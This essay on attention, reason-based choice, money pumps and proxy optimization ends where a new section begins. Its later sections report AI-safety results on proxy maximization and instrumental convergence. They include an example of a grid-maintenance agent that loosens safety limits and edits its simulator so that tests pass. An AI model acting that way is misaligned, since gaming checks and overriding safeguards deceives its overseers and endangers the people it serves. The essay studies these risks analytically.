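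Months with more points still came to mind more often, though the effect was modest. In three experiments with 324, 373 and 326 participants after exclusions, a month's odds of coming to mind rose by roughly 16% to 32% for each standard deviation in its points. The points had no detectable influence on which month people picked from those they had thought of, whereas the third letter had a very large influence. In another experiment, where every month lost points, months with smaller losses were not noticeably more likely to come to mind, so this kind of learning may work mainly for gains.

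When people were asked which dinner they would least want someone to cook for them, foods they liked still came to mind. This happened over six times as often as people choosing the dinner they most wanted thought of foods they disliked. A similar experiment with months gave results in the same direction, though Morris and colleagues call it preliminary.

So noticing seems to depend partly on a learned quantity. That makes it harder to claim that values held as attention policies can do without quantities altogether. It also suggests that people have limited control over what they notice. Someone can sincerely adopt a policy of looking for one thing and still keep thinking of whatever has rewarded her before. If the reward was a poor proxy for what she cares about, the options she thinks of will be skewed towards what was rewarded, even when she judges them well.

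But these experiments tested which options come to mind, and the researchers told participants which consideration to use when choosing, whether chewiness or the third letter. Nobody had to notice that a friend was lonely or that a remark might hurt someone. People may learn to notice such things from past rewards too, but the experiments didn't test this. Suitability also had some influence on which foods came to mind, so people can search with a purpose to some extent.

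### Paying for attention

The strongest case for a hidden quantity comes from economists and psychologists who treat attention as a limited resource to allocate. In rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a person decides how much to find out before she chooses. She maximizes the expected value of her choice minus a penalty proportional to how much the information reduces her uncertainty.

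Suppose a woman can go to a familiar restaurant worth 0.7 to her, or to one of two new ones. One of the new restaurants is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but she has no idea which. She can read as many reviews as she likes, but reading takes attention. The table shows the best she can do with the new restaurants under two different penalties for attention, using the standard measure of information, in nats.

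| | Attention costs 1 per unit | Attention costs 0.25 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she picks the wonderful place | 73% | 98% |
| What she spends on attention | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Expected value after paying for attention | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| What she does | Goes to the familiar place and reads nothing | Reads reviews and ignores the familiar place |

When learning about the restaurants takes more effort, she never considers the new ones, and when it takes less, she stops considering the familiar one. The theory can therefore explain both what she pays attention to and which options she seriously considers, which is what a policy about noticing was supposed to explain. It can also explain why she reads more reviews before dinner with an old friend than before lunch on a Tuesday, because more is at stake at the dinner.

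Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended the idea to thinking in general under the name "resource-rational analysis". They ask which of the mental procedures a brain could run would give the best results, after accounting for the time and effort it takes. The simulation by Morris and colleagues is an argument of this kind. The approach can even make sense of the dental patients who thought of their favourite foods. Thinking of things one likes is quick and usually helpful, so it could be the best habit overall, although it was little use that evening.

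This avoids much of Simon's objection. The woman doesn't have to calculate the value of attention or search for the best way to search. Evolution and her own experience could have given her good habits without any calculation, just as people catch balls without solving equations.

A researcher who is free to choose how much time or effort noticing takes can make almost any pattern of attention look optimal. If someone never notices that her colleagues are unhappy, the researcher can suppose that noticing takes her too much effort. To test the theory, researchers have to fix these assumptions in advance, for example by changing how much time people have and predicting how many options they will consider. Even then, they have to take the payoffs as given. The table assumes that one restaurant is worth 1 and another 0.7. It can't explain why intimacy makes a restaurant worth more to this woman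 than fast service does, which is what Edelman wanted to find out by asking about her values.

The two accounts also make different predictions about what people do when they no longer need a policy to get results. Drivers who would let a machine watch the road fit the idea that attention takes effort that people would rather save. A father at his daughter's first concert will keep listening even if someone is recording it or he already knows that she will play well. A resource-rational theorist can make the model fit by adding listening to the things he values. But the model then counts attention itself as a benefit, so the effort of attention no longer explains why he is listening.

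## A formal model of noticing and weighing

Rational inattention starts with what each restaurant is worth to a diner and derives how much she should find out. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) goes in the opposite direction, deriving a person's preferences from the considerations that move her.

Their model has two parts. One is the set of considerations that affect her preferences at the moment, which they call her motivating reasons. This set can change from one situation to the next. The other is a weighing relation, a single fixed ranking of bundles of considerations. To find out which of two options she prefers, take the motivating reasons that are true of each and see which bundle ranks higher:

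x ≿_M y if and only if {R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y}

Here M is her set of motivating reasons, x ≿_M y means she ranks x at least as high as y when those reasons motivate her, and ≥ is the weighing relation.

The simplest weighing relation gives each consideration a number and adds the numbers up. Suppose the woman choosing a restaurant gives intimacy a weight of 3, and low price and quick service a weight of 2 each. Restaurant A is intimate but slow and expensive, while Restaurant B is cheap and fast but not intimate.

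| What she notices | A | B | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy and price | 3 | 2 | A |
| Price and speed | 0 | 4 | B |
| All three | 3 | 4 | B |

Her weights are the same in every row, so only what she notices can explain why she changes her mind. In decision theory, economists usually treat her basic preferences as fixed, so only new information about what her actions will lead to can change what she wants to do. Dietrich and List think this leaves out people like the workaholic who recovers from an illness and no longer wants to live for work, even though he may have learned very few new facts.

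The model also separates two kinds of disagreement. If the woman's friend would rather go to B, he may have noticed how fast it is, and she may agree once he mentions it. If they have noticed the same things and weigh them differently, pointing things out won't resolve the disagreement. Dietrich and List leave open whether discussion can also change people's weights.

### Two axioms

Dietrich and List prove that one weighing relation can generate all of someone's preferences, whichever reasons move her, if and only if two axioms hold. They assume that if two sets of reasons could each move her, so could the reasons the two sets share.

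According to the first axiom, she is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. If only intimacy and price move her, she doesn't mind which of two cheap, noisy restaurants she goes to, even if one has a better wine list. According to the second axiom, her preference between two options stays the same when new reasons start to move her, as long as none of the new reasons is true of either option. If she starts to care about parking and neither A nor B has any, she ranks A and B as before.

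The second axiom is easier to doubt. Dietrich and List imagine a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts to consider whether dinner comes with Bordeaux. This makes his attitude to food more sophisticated, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, even though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another reason must have started to motivate him at the same time, such as whether the food is sophisticated, and that the vegan restaurant's food is. This is plausible here, but if a theorist can add an unmentioned reason whenever the axiom seems to fail, no behaviour could count against it.

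Adding up separate weights for each property is only a special case of weighing. A low price might count in favour of most restaurants but against one that serves oysters, in which case the weight of price depends on the restaurant's other properties. Dietrich and List allow for this because their weighing relation ranks whole bundles of properties.

The axioms don't guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive. Suppose cars can be fast, big or green, and every car on the market has exactly two of these features. A buyer ranks "only fast" above "only big", "only big" above "only green", and "only green" above "only fast". Her weighing relation contains a cycle, but her preferences among the three cars are consistent whichever features move her, because she never has to rank those three bundles together. If the market also had cars with just one feature each and a car with none, she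 would have to put all the bundles in order. Dietrich and List prove that such cycles can't occur when the options are this varied.

### Unnoticed, or noticed and set aside

A motivating reason has to affect someone's preferences, so the model can't distinguish between a consideration she hasn't noticed, one she has noticed but refuses to count, and one with a weight of zero. The table would have the same totals if she noticed everything every time and her weights changed instead.

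A passing remark could help us tell these apart. Suppose the woman has noticed only intimacy and price and is about to book A, when someone mentions that B is very quick. If she had merely failed to notice this, B now scores 4 to A's 3, and she changes her booking. That would be odd when she is meeting an old friend. She would more likely say that she isn't in a hurry tonight. In that case she either gives speed no weight on such evenings or, in McDowell's terms, lets the friendship silence it. The numerical example shows how noticing can change a choice, but it makes her seem more easily distracted than most people who care about their friends.

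One could instead suppose that she notices everything and cares whether a restaurant is as intimate as the occasion calls for. This consideration has a weight of 5 and replaces the weight of 3 for intimacy itself. With her friend, A beats B by 5 to 4. On a working Tuesday, the occasion doesn't call for intimacy, so B beats A by 4 to 0. She makes the same two choices as before, but now the remark about speed makes no difference.

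Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, treat these as two ways in which a situation can affect a choice. Their example is guests choosing from a fruit basket. Pauline likes large fruit but avoids taking the last of any kind, because that would be rude. She always cares about the same things, but whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. William is just as polite unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit. Dietrich and List suggest that Pauline's kind of dependence often reflects sophisticated reasoning, while William's often reflects limited rationality.

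An attention policy can look like either. Someone who always looks for intimacy when she sees old friends and for speed on working days is moved by different things on different days, as William is. But she has decided what to look for and when, and she would stand by that decision, which William presumably wouldn't.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that choices alone can't show which considerations move someone. Suppose a woman picks coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We could predict her choice equally well by supposing that only the colour of the cup moves her. Swapping the cups would settle this case, but an observer can't separate features that always come together. Dietrich and List suggest also using what people say about their choices and measurements of how their brains respond, and preferring explanations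 that involve few considerations.

### When attention hides whole options

Economists have mostly modelled limited attention differently. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a shopper who has a fixed ranking of all the options but notices only some of them, and picks the best of those. The model assumes that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results meets this condition if that page stays the same when an item on the second page sells out. Someone who notices more products as a crowded shelf empties may not meet it.

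Such a shopper can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of whether choices are consistent. The axiom requires that if she ever picks A when B is available, she never picks B when A is available. Suppose we add a third restaurant, D, which is fast but neither cheap nor intimate. Suppose also that seeing D on a list makes her think about speed, and that without it she thinks only about intimacy and price.

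| Restaurants on the list | A | B | D | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | | A |
| A, B and D | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| B and D | | 4 | 2 | B |
| A and D | 3 | | 2 | A |

Adding D, which she never picks, changes her choice from A to B. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect and have found it in choices among job candidates, medical treatments and many other things.

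Dietrich and List can explain her choices by saying she saw every restaurant each time but thought about speed only when D was on the list. Masatlioglu and colleagues can explain them without any change in what she cares about. She may prefer B to A all along but overlook B unless D draws her attention to it, or she may prefer A but overlook it when all three are on the list. Both of these explanations fit all four choices, but they differ on which restaurant she would be happier with.

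Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion only when every such story supports it. If removing an option that she didn't choose changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and must prefer her original choice to it. In the table, this establishes only that she prefers B to D. They prove that their model fits someone's choices exactly when the preferences found this way never form a cycle.

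This condition is weaker than the usual axiom, but some choices still violate it. It also differs from a condition that several similar models share, which Masatlioglu and colleagues call Weak WARP. Under Weak WARP, if someone picks A over B when those are the only two options, and also picks A from a long list that includes both, they can't pick B from a shorter version of that list that still includes both. People do make such choices, however. A single decoy can shift a choice between two options, but in a 2009 experiment, Teppan and Felfernig found that adding a decoy for each option led people to choose as if there were no decoys.

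Ignoring attention can also lead to bad conclusions about what is good for people. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed that if someone never picks x when y is available, but sometimes picks y when x is available, then y is better for her. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles, each with room for two products. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, and puts t there only if the others leave room. A shopper who likes t best, then x, then z, then y, visits only the first aisle. While y is in stock she never sees x, so she never buys it, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would count y as better for her. But with all four products in stock she buys z. When y runs out she switches to x, and when z runs out too she switches to t. It follows that she prefers z to y and x to z, and therefore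 x to y.

*Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of this one. So even a complete record of someone's choices will often fit several accounts of how she made them. Knowing whether the woman opened restaurant B's menu would be more useful than a record of her choices for finding out whether she overlooked the restaurant or saw it and didn't think about speed.

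### The argument that she is a maximizer in disguise

If a record of choices fits so many models, perhaps it always fits the simplest one. Someone could argue as follows that attention policies make no difference to what kind of agent she is:

1. In every situation, she chooses one of the options open to her.
2. Whatever she chooses, someone can write down a function that gives it a higher number than the alternatives.
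3. An agent whose choices always score highest on some function is maximizing that function.
4. So she is a utility maximizer.
5. Utility maximizers tend to push whatever they maximize to extremes, so she will too.

She picks A over B on one evening and B over A on another, so no function that scores restaurants alone can do what the second step requires. The function has to score each restaurant together with the situation in which she finds it. This is the unrestricted redescription of options that Broome's rule was meant to prevent, and Dietrich and List show in their 2016 paper that it always works. If "A on Friday, after reading my friend's letter" and "A on Tuesday, with a meeting at two" count as separate options, each option turns up only once, and no two choices can conflict. The function can then give 1 to whatever she picks and 0 to everything else.

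The same trick works for a woman who chooses restaurants by throwing dice. It also can't predict her choice next Friday, because next Friday's options have no numbers until she has chosen. Dietrich and List admit that their own model has this weakness if a theorist is allowed to count "being A in this exact situation" as a consideration.

The argument is right in a less trivial way, though, because the woman in Dietrich and List's model does maximize at any given moment. Each set of considerations that might move her determines a utility function over restaurants, and she picks the restaurant that scores highest on the current one. Dietrich and List also extend the model to uncertain options, which she ranks by their expected weight. They describe standard decision theory as the special case in which the set of considerations is fixed and large enough to allow any utility function.

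The last step needs more than this. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss a moral theory on which people should bring about at least 80% as much total welfare as any alternative would. They represent it with one consideration, whether an option meets this standard, and rank options that meet it above options that don't. Someone who follows the theory is then maximizing on a scale with two values, but it doesn't follow that she will keep looking for more welfare once she has met the standard. Whether a maximizer goes to extremes depends on the function it maximizes, and the argument doesn't limit which function that is.

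### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute for decades. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival moral theory is to rank outcomes so that a consequentialist reaches all the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which people should keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. A consequentialist can agree with this theory about which acts are right by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't.

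Lena's case is only a little harder. She keeps her promise to Tom even though telling his secret would lead five friends to keep theirs. The ranking has to be specific to her, with her own broken promise below five broken promises by other people. Each of her friends gets a different ranking. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes a version for an absolute ban on lying, in which each person gives infinite disvalue to her own lies.

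The philosopher Jamie Dreier uses this to argue that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. He thinks that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that always gives the same verdicts, and that two theories that necessarily agree differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Critics have attacked both of his premises. Some theories seem to have no consequentialist counterpart. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when there is also a big one, but not when the only other slice is small. No ranking of slices fits both verdicts. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) defines consequentialism as broadly as he can, requiring only that right acts maximize the good, and still finds three kinds of theory that it can't accommodate. One kind allows moral dilemmas. If a man has made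 two promises and can keep only one, such a theory may count whatever he does as wrong, but a consequentialist has to permit the option with the best outcome.

The guest's defender can reply that "the medium slice when it is the biggest" and "the medium slice when it isn't" are different options. This redescription is better than treating every situation as unique, because it uses one feature, being the biggest on offer, which also predicts what the guest will do with pies. But the theorist can find that feature only by asking what the guest pays attention to.

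Dreier's other premise is that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory. As Douglas Portmore points out, moral theories are also meant to explain what makes acts right, and two theories can agree on every act but disagree about why those acts are right or wrong. Redescription also works in the other direction. A Kantian could hold that right acts show proper respect for humanity, and that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure. This Kantian theory would give all the same verdicts as utilitarianism.

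We could similarly describe any maximizer as having an attention policy. Dietrich and List represent utilitarianism as a theory on which the only thing that matters about an option is how much total welfare it produces. On this account, a utilitarian looks for the same single consideration in every option. If any agent with an attention policy can also be described as a maximizer, then neither description alone shows how an agent will behave next.

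Consequentializing can still be useful. Seth Lazar does it to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. If Lena thinks a remark has a one in ten chance of giving away Tom's secret, the rule "keep your promises" doesn't settle whether she may make the remark, but a number for how bad it would be to reveal the secret can help. The number has to be finite, or it would paralyse her as a lexical ranking would.

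### A program that copies the water level

The difference between kinds of utility function is easier to see in a simple program than in a moral theory. Suppose a program reads the level of a reservoir each morning and writes it in a log. The program can also open and close the gates that let water in and out, but its designers want it to record the level and leave the water alone.

They might try a utility function over states, which depends only on how things are at the end of the day. An obvious choice is to minimize the mismatch between the water level and the log, but the program can also do this by changing the water level.

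| | Level and log at dawn | If it copies the level | If it moves the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 m and 4 m | 6 m and 6 m | 4 m and 4 m |
| Tuesday | 4 m and 6 m | 4 m and 4 m | 6 m and 6 m |

Copying and moving the water both bring the mismatch to zero, so minimizing the mismatch doesn't favor copying. If the log is slow to respond or someone has locked it, the program will do better by draining the reservoir.

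Using a different function of the same two numbers won't help. The function has to score "6 m and 6 m" above "4 m and 4 m" to favour copying on Monday, and below it to favour copying on Tuesday. So a utility function over these states rules out some behaviour, including a strict preference for copying on both days.

A utility function over whole histories can depend on everything that happens, including the reservoir's level at dawn and what changed it. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the program copies the level and never touches the gates, and 0 to the rest. The program maximizes this function by doing what its designers want. But any other behaviour, such as draining the reservoir every Thursday, also maximizes some function over histories, so nobody could predict anything about the program from knowing only that it maximizes one.

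The argument that every agent is really a maximizer goes wrong here because its second step holds for functions over histories, while its last step is plausible mainly for functions that reward having more of something in the final state. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't connect the two steps, because it takes the outcomes as given without specifying whether they are states or histories.

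A defender of utility functions over states can add to the state a record of whether the program has used the gates. This solves the problem for the gates, but the program might also move the sensor or ask a farmer upstream to release water. The designers want the log to show what the level would have been without interference, and the final level doesn't reveal that.

Some functions over histories are informative too. The one that rewards copying is short, and it predicts what the program will do tomorrow because its designers chose which features of a history should count. The main feature is whether the program wrote down what it found, so the function nearly describes the policy the designers wanted.

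### Money pumps

Even if the woman isn't already maximizing some quantity, someone could argue that she should, because people who choose differently in different contexts can lose money for nothing. Suppose she has a booking at B. A message from her friend makes her think about intimacy as well as price, and she pays a dollar to move the booking to A. Then she sees a poster about quick lunches, thinks about price and speed, and pays a dollar to move it back. She now has her original booking and two dollars less. She cared about money throughout, so she can't say the loss didn't matter to her at the time.

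Another person who controlled what she noticed could repeat this until she ran out of money. The television advertisement with the eggs and the walnut shows that advertisers do try to control which features people think about.

Dietrich and List's car buyer has the same problem in a different form. Suppose that when she compares two cars, only the features on which they differ affect her choice. Her choices then run in a circle, like those of the buyer who compared cars for speed, safety and looks, and a dealer could charge her a fee each time she switched cars. Fixed numerical weights would prevent this if she noticed every difference between the cars, because adding up the weighted differences always ranks the cars in the same order as comparing their totals. If she overlooked some differences, her choices could still run in a circle.

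One reply is to make the context part of the option, as Broome does with cars. A quiet dinner with an old friend is a different option from a quiet lunch alone, so a woman who pays to change her booking when her plans change isn't being exploited. But the poster didn't change her plans. She would be meeting the same friend at the same table, and she would probably be annoyed to learn why she had moved the booking. If a person's own later judgement determines whether two situations differ, this reply works for Pauline, who would stand by her manners, but not for William.

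She could also treat her preferences as incomplete. A beats B on some sets of considerations and loses to it on others, so perhaps she should conclude that neither is better overall, and pay to switch only when the new option wins on every set. Then no sequence of posters could cost her money. But she would also keep a booking at B after reading her friend's message, when she ought to change it.

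A looser rule would let her switch whenever the new option isn't worse overall, but she can then lose out in another way. Suppose she has a booking at A that comes with a free dessert. She swaps it for B, since neither is better, and then swaps B for A without the dessert, for the same reason. She ends up with a worse booking than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but then she has to remember what she gave up, and whether she accepts A without the dessert depends on how she came to have B. Like the program that copies the water level, she follows a rule that no ranking of final results captures.

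In a third approach, which decision theorists call resolute choice, the woman makes a plan and keeps to it, even when she would now rank the options differently. Bratman's diner does this when she refuses the second glass of wine. An attention policy could work the same way. If the woman has decided to look for intimacy whenever she meets old friends, the occasion should determine what she looks for, not the poster. This depends on how well she can control what influences her, and the dental patients who kept thinking of their favourite foods suggest that this control is limited. A resolute person also needs a way to tell a distraction from a good reason to change her plan. If the poster had said that restaurant A had closed after a fire, she should have paid attention to it.

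If she noticed everything every time and her weights were fixed, she would rank restaurants in one consistent order, and nobody could pump money out of her. But in the original example, she would choose B by 4 to 3 and meet her old friend at the cheap, fast place. To avoid that without letting every poster sway her, she needs either weights that depend on the occasion or a policy about what to count on which occasions.

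## Where extreme choices come from

Extremal behaviour drives something of value to a very low level. Choosing the wrong restaurant for one evening is a mistake, but it doesn't have that effect. An agent usually has to keep pushing in one direction to do that much damage. Whether it does depends on what it notices, how it weighs those things, which rule it uses to choose, and which options it comes across. We can change these one at a time in a small example.

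### Ten posts at a clinic

A clinic has money for ten posts, which its manager can split between doctors and nurses. With *a* doctors and *b* nurses, it treats a × b patients a day. No real clinic follows a formula this simple, but doctors and nurses need each other. In this clinic, ten doctors without a nurse would treat nobody. It now has five of each and treats 25 patients a day.

Here is what five different managers would do.

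| How the manager chooses | Doctors and nurses | Patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes a score of 3 points per doctor and 2 per nurse | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| Maximizes the number of patients, a × b | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| Notices only doctors and maximizes their number | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| Notices only doctors and takes the first split with at least 4 | From 4 and 6 to 10 and 0 | 0 to 25 |
| Takes the first split with at least 4 of each | 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4 | 24 or 25 |

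The manager who maximizes the number of patients leaves the clinic as it is, so maximizing doesn't always lead to extreme choices. Noticing everything doesn't always prevent them either, since the manager with the points score notices nurses and counts them in a split's favour but still ends up with no nurses.

For a manager who notices only doctors, the choice rule makes a large difference. If she maximizes, she will keep no nurses. If she is satisfied with at least four doctors, she will accept the first option she considers that meets this standard, whether that is the present staff or a consultant's plan for ten doctors. Seven splits meet her standard, and if each is equally likely to come up first, the clinic will treat 17 patients on average, with a one in seven chance of treating none.

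The order hardly matters to the manager who requires at least four of each, since the worst split she could accept treats 24 patients. But this depends on her noticing both kinds of staff and on somebody setting her standards well. If she required only one of each, she might accept nine doctors and one nurse, who would treat nine patients. If she required six of each, she would never find an acceptable split.

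A manager can deliberately protect only what she notices. Maximizing removes the things she overlooks, while satisficing leaves them to chance. The order in which she considers splits matters when the ones she would accept differ greatly in how many patients they treat.

### Fixed weights and corners

Under the points score, replacing a nurse with a doctor gains one point whether the clinic has nine nurses left or one, so the manager has no reason to stop until she runs out of nurses. Mathematicians call such a score linear. If the limits on what is possible are also linear, as with a fixed number of posts, some corner of the set of possibilities always has the highest score. Other splits can match it only if the weights tie, as they would if doctors and nurses earned three points each.

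When the manager maximizes patients instead, replacing a nurse with a doctor changes the number treated by b − a − 1, where a is the number of doctors and b the number of nurses. With two doctors and eight nurses, the swap adds five patients. With five of each, it would lose one, so she stops.

The shape of the score can matter much more than the weights. Suppose a manager keeps the mistaken weights of 3 and 2 but uses them as powers, maximizing a³ × b². She hires six doctors and four nurses, who treat 24 patients. That is one fewer than the maximum, whereas the clinic treated none when she used the same weights in a sum.

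Fixed weights are also less dangerous when the limits are curved. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a world that contains some amount of happiness, x, and some amount of beauty, y, where the true value is simply x + y and resources limit the two by

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness uses up twice as much as the one before. Someone who maximizes happiness plus beauty therefore stops at about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. In this example, she goes to an extreme only if she leaves beauty out, perhaps because it is hard to measure. Maximizing happiness alone gives her 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

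### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. A robot works for her, but its proxy includes only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, and every attribute has a lowest possible level. They show that if the robot's efforts settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level there.

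To prove this, suppose the robot has finished optimizing and an unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. This would raise its score, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

The argument works only if the attributes compete for resources. If a separate fund paid for the nurses, a manager who counted only doctors would have no reason to dismiss them. The robot must also always want more. A robot that stopped at four doctors would have no use for the money it saved on nurses.

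Low levels of some attributes needn't be a disaster overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a second theorem with two further conditions. The first, which they call compactness, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. Under these conditions, maximizing the proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any level she names.

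Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The true value is highest, at 20, when each is 5. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they maximize revenue plus quality. If nothing can fall below zero, the site ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a true value of about 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rose for a while before it fell, so early results would have encouraged the designers to continue.

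Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for two reasons. It doesn't guarantee harm. If his world of happiness and beauty starts with 2 of each, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too. He proposes a simpler condition called "Actual Balance", which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. The clinic meets this condition, since it has five nurses and would treat fewer than 25 patients without them. A clinic with ten doctors and no nurses doesn't, because its number of nurses is already at the minimum.

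Neth's condition seems the better guide, because a manager can often judge whether losing all the nurses would be worse than the current situation. But the theorems only describe the eventual result of maximizing, not how soon it starts to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, the person works out how much she would gain from a little more of each attribute, relative to what it costs. She then tells the robot to trade the least valuable attribute for the most valuable and hold the rest fixed. At a clinic with seven doctors and three nurses, another nurse adds seven patients and another doctor adds three, so she would tell the robot to hire nurses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible state if the value and cost functions are smooth and suitably curved.

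This is close to an attention policy of looking for whatever is most neglected, like that of Radner's manager who puts out fires. Neth objects that it requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests, more modestly, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. That requires someone who can notice a decline before the nurses have gone, without knowing its cause.

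### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which matter here.

A measure may track value under ordinary conditions but not under unusual ones. Jessica Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. Factories that make more paperclips are generally more useful to their owners, but one that made an astronomical number would probably be a disaster. The clinic is similar. With one, two, three, four or five doctors out of ten, it treats 9, 16, 21, 24 or 25 patients. A researcher who had seen only clinics like these would find the number of doctors an excellent guide to the number of patients treated, and would recommend hiring ten.

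Random error alone can also make a measure misleading. Suppose a diner estimates the quality of ten restaurants that are equally good. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and she will pick the restaurant with the highest. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the largest of the ten averages about 1.5, so she can expect the restaurant to fall short of her estimate by that much. With 1,000 restaurants, the largest error averages about 3.2. Decision analysts call this expected disappointment the optimizer's curse.

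The curse doesn't make her choice extreme, or even bad. Suppose the restaurants' true quality varies as much as the errors do. The next table gives the averages.

| | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality of the restaurant she picks | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Its true quality | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Her disappointment | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Searching more widely doubles her disappointment but also the quality of her dinner. She can correct for the curse by halving every estimate, which doesn't change the ranking.

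Searching more widely becomes dangerous when very large errors in judging quality are more common than very large differences in quality. Suppose one restaurant in 1,000 is terrible but has bought so many fake reviews that it always comes top. A diner who picks the top-rated of ten restaurants has a 1% chance of eating at such a place. If she picks from 1,000, the chance is 63%. If the place is terrible enough, the wider search gives her a worse evening on average.

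Comparing more options makes it more likely that one will rank first because of an error in its score. Considering more about each option, such as whether all of a restaurant's reviews appeared in one week, can expose these errors. Someone who examines a few restaurants closely is therefore less likely to be misled by such an error than someone who ranks every restaurant in the country by one number.

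### Why so many goals call for resources

The manager who maximized a × b did no harm, but only because the number of posts was fixed. With twelve posts she could hire six of each and treat 36 patients. The manager with the points score and the one who counts doctors would also like twelve posts. They disagree completely about whom to hire, but each does better with more posts and has to stay in the job to hire anyone.

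Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same means, such as money, influence and their own survival. Resources are useful for almost any goal, and keeping options open is useful for a similar reason. If one corridor leads to a single room and another leads to three, and an agent's favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four, the agent has a three in four chance of taking the second corridor.

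Suppose the manager can get her extra posts by taking them from the town's fire brigade. The quantity a × b was right for dividing ten posts within a clinic, but it doesn't account for fires. If she can take posts from the fire brigade, she needs a quantity that covers the brigade's work too, and it has to cover more as she gains access to more services. This links instrumental convergence to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because a more capable agent can take resources from more of the things its objective leaves out.

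The strength of this tendency depends on the goal and on the drawbacks of seeking power. Seizing posts takes effort and makes enemies, so a manager with modest aims may prefer not to try. The program that copies the water level without touching the gates gains nothing from controlling more gates. Designers also don't pick goals at random, so counting corridors doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power.

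Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show how much a designer would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. They consider agents that maximize a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes, and they attribute catastrophe to such agents' competence. An untrained robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce some strange pattern.

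They also describe an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on how the software does in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its designers could forbid both moves once they had thought of them. But Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such moves in advance, and they prove a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain:

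bits needed ≥ d / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The quantity d grows with the gap between the performance the designer requires and what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary goal. If the designer requires a score of 0.5 and maximizing an arbitrary goal would score 0.001, d is about 4. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

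A phone can store that easily. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because describing one outcome for the grid might take terabytes. But their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human values don't fit that assumption, since anyone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. A second theorem lets outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but it still assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. The bound therefore applies best to agents that generalize poorly, and a very capable agent might generalize well.

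Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour, provided the agent is kept close to that behaviour.

### Choosing at random from the better options

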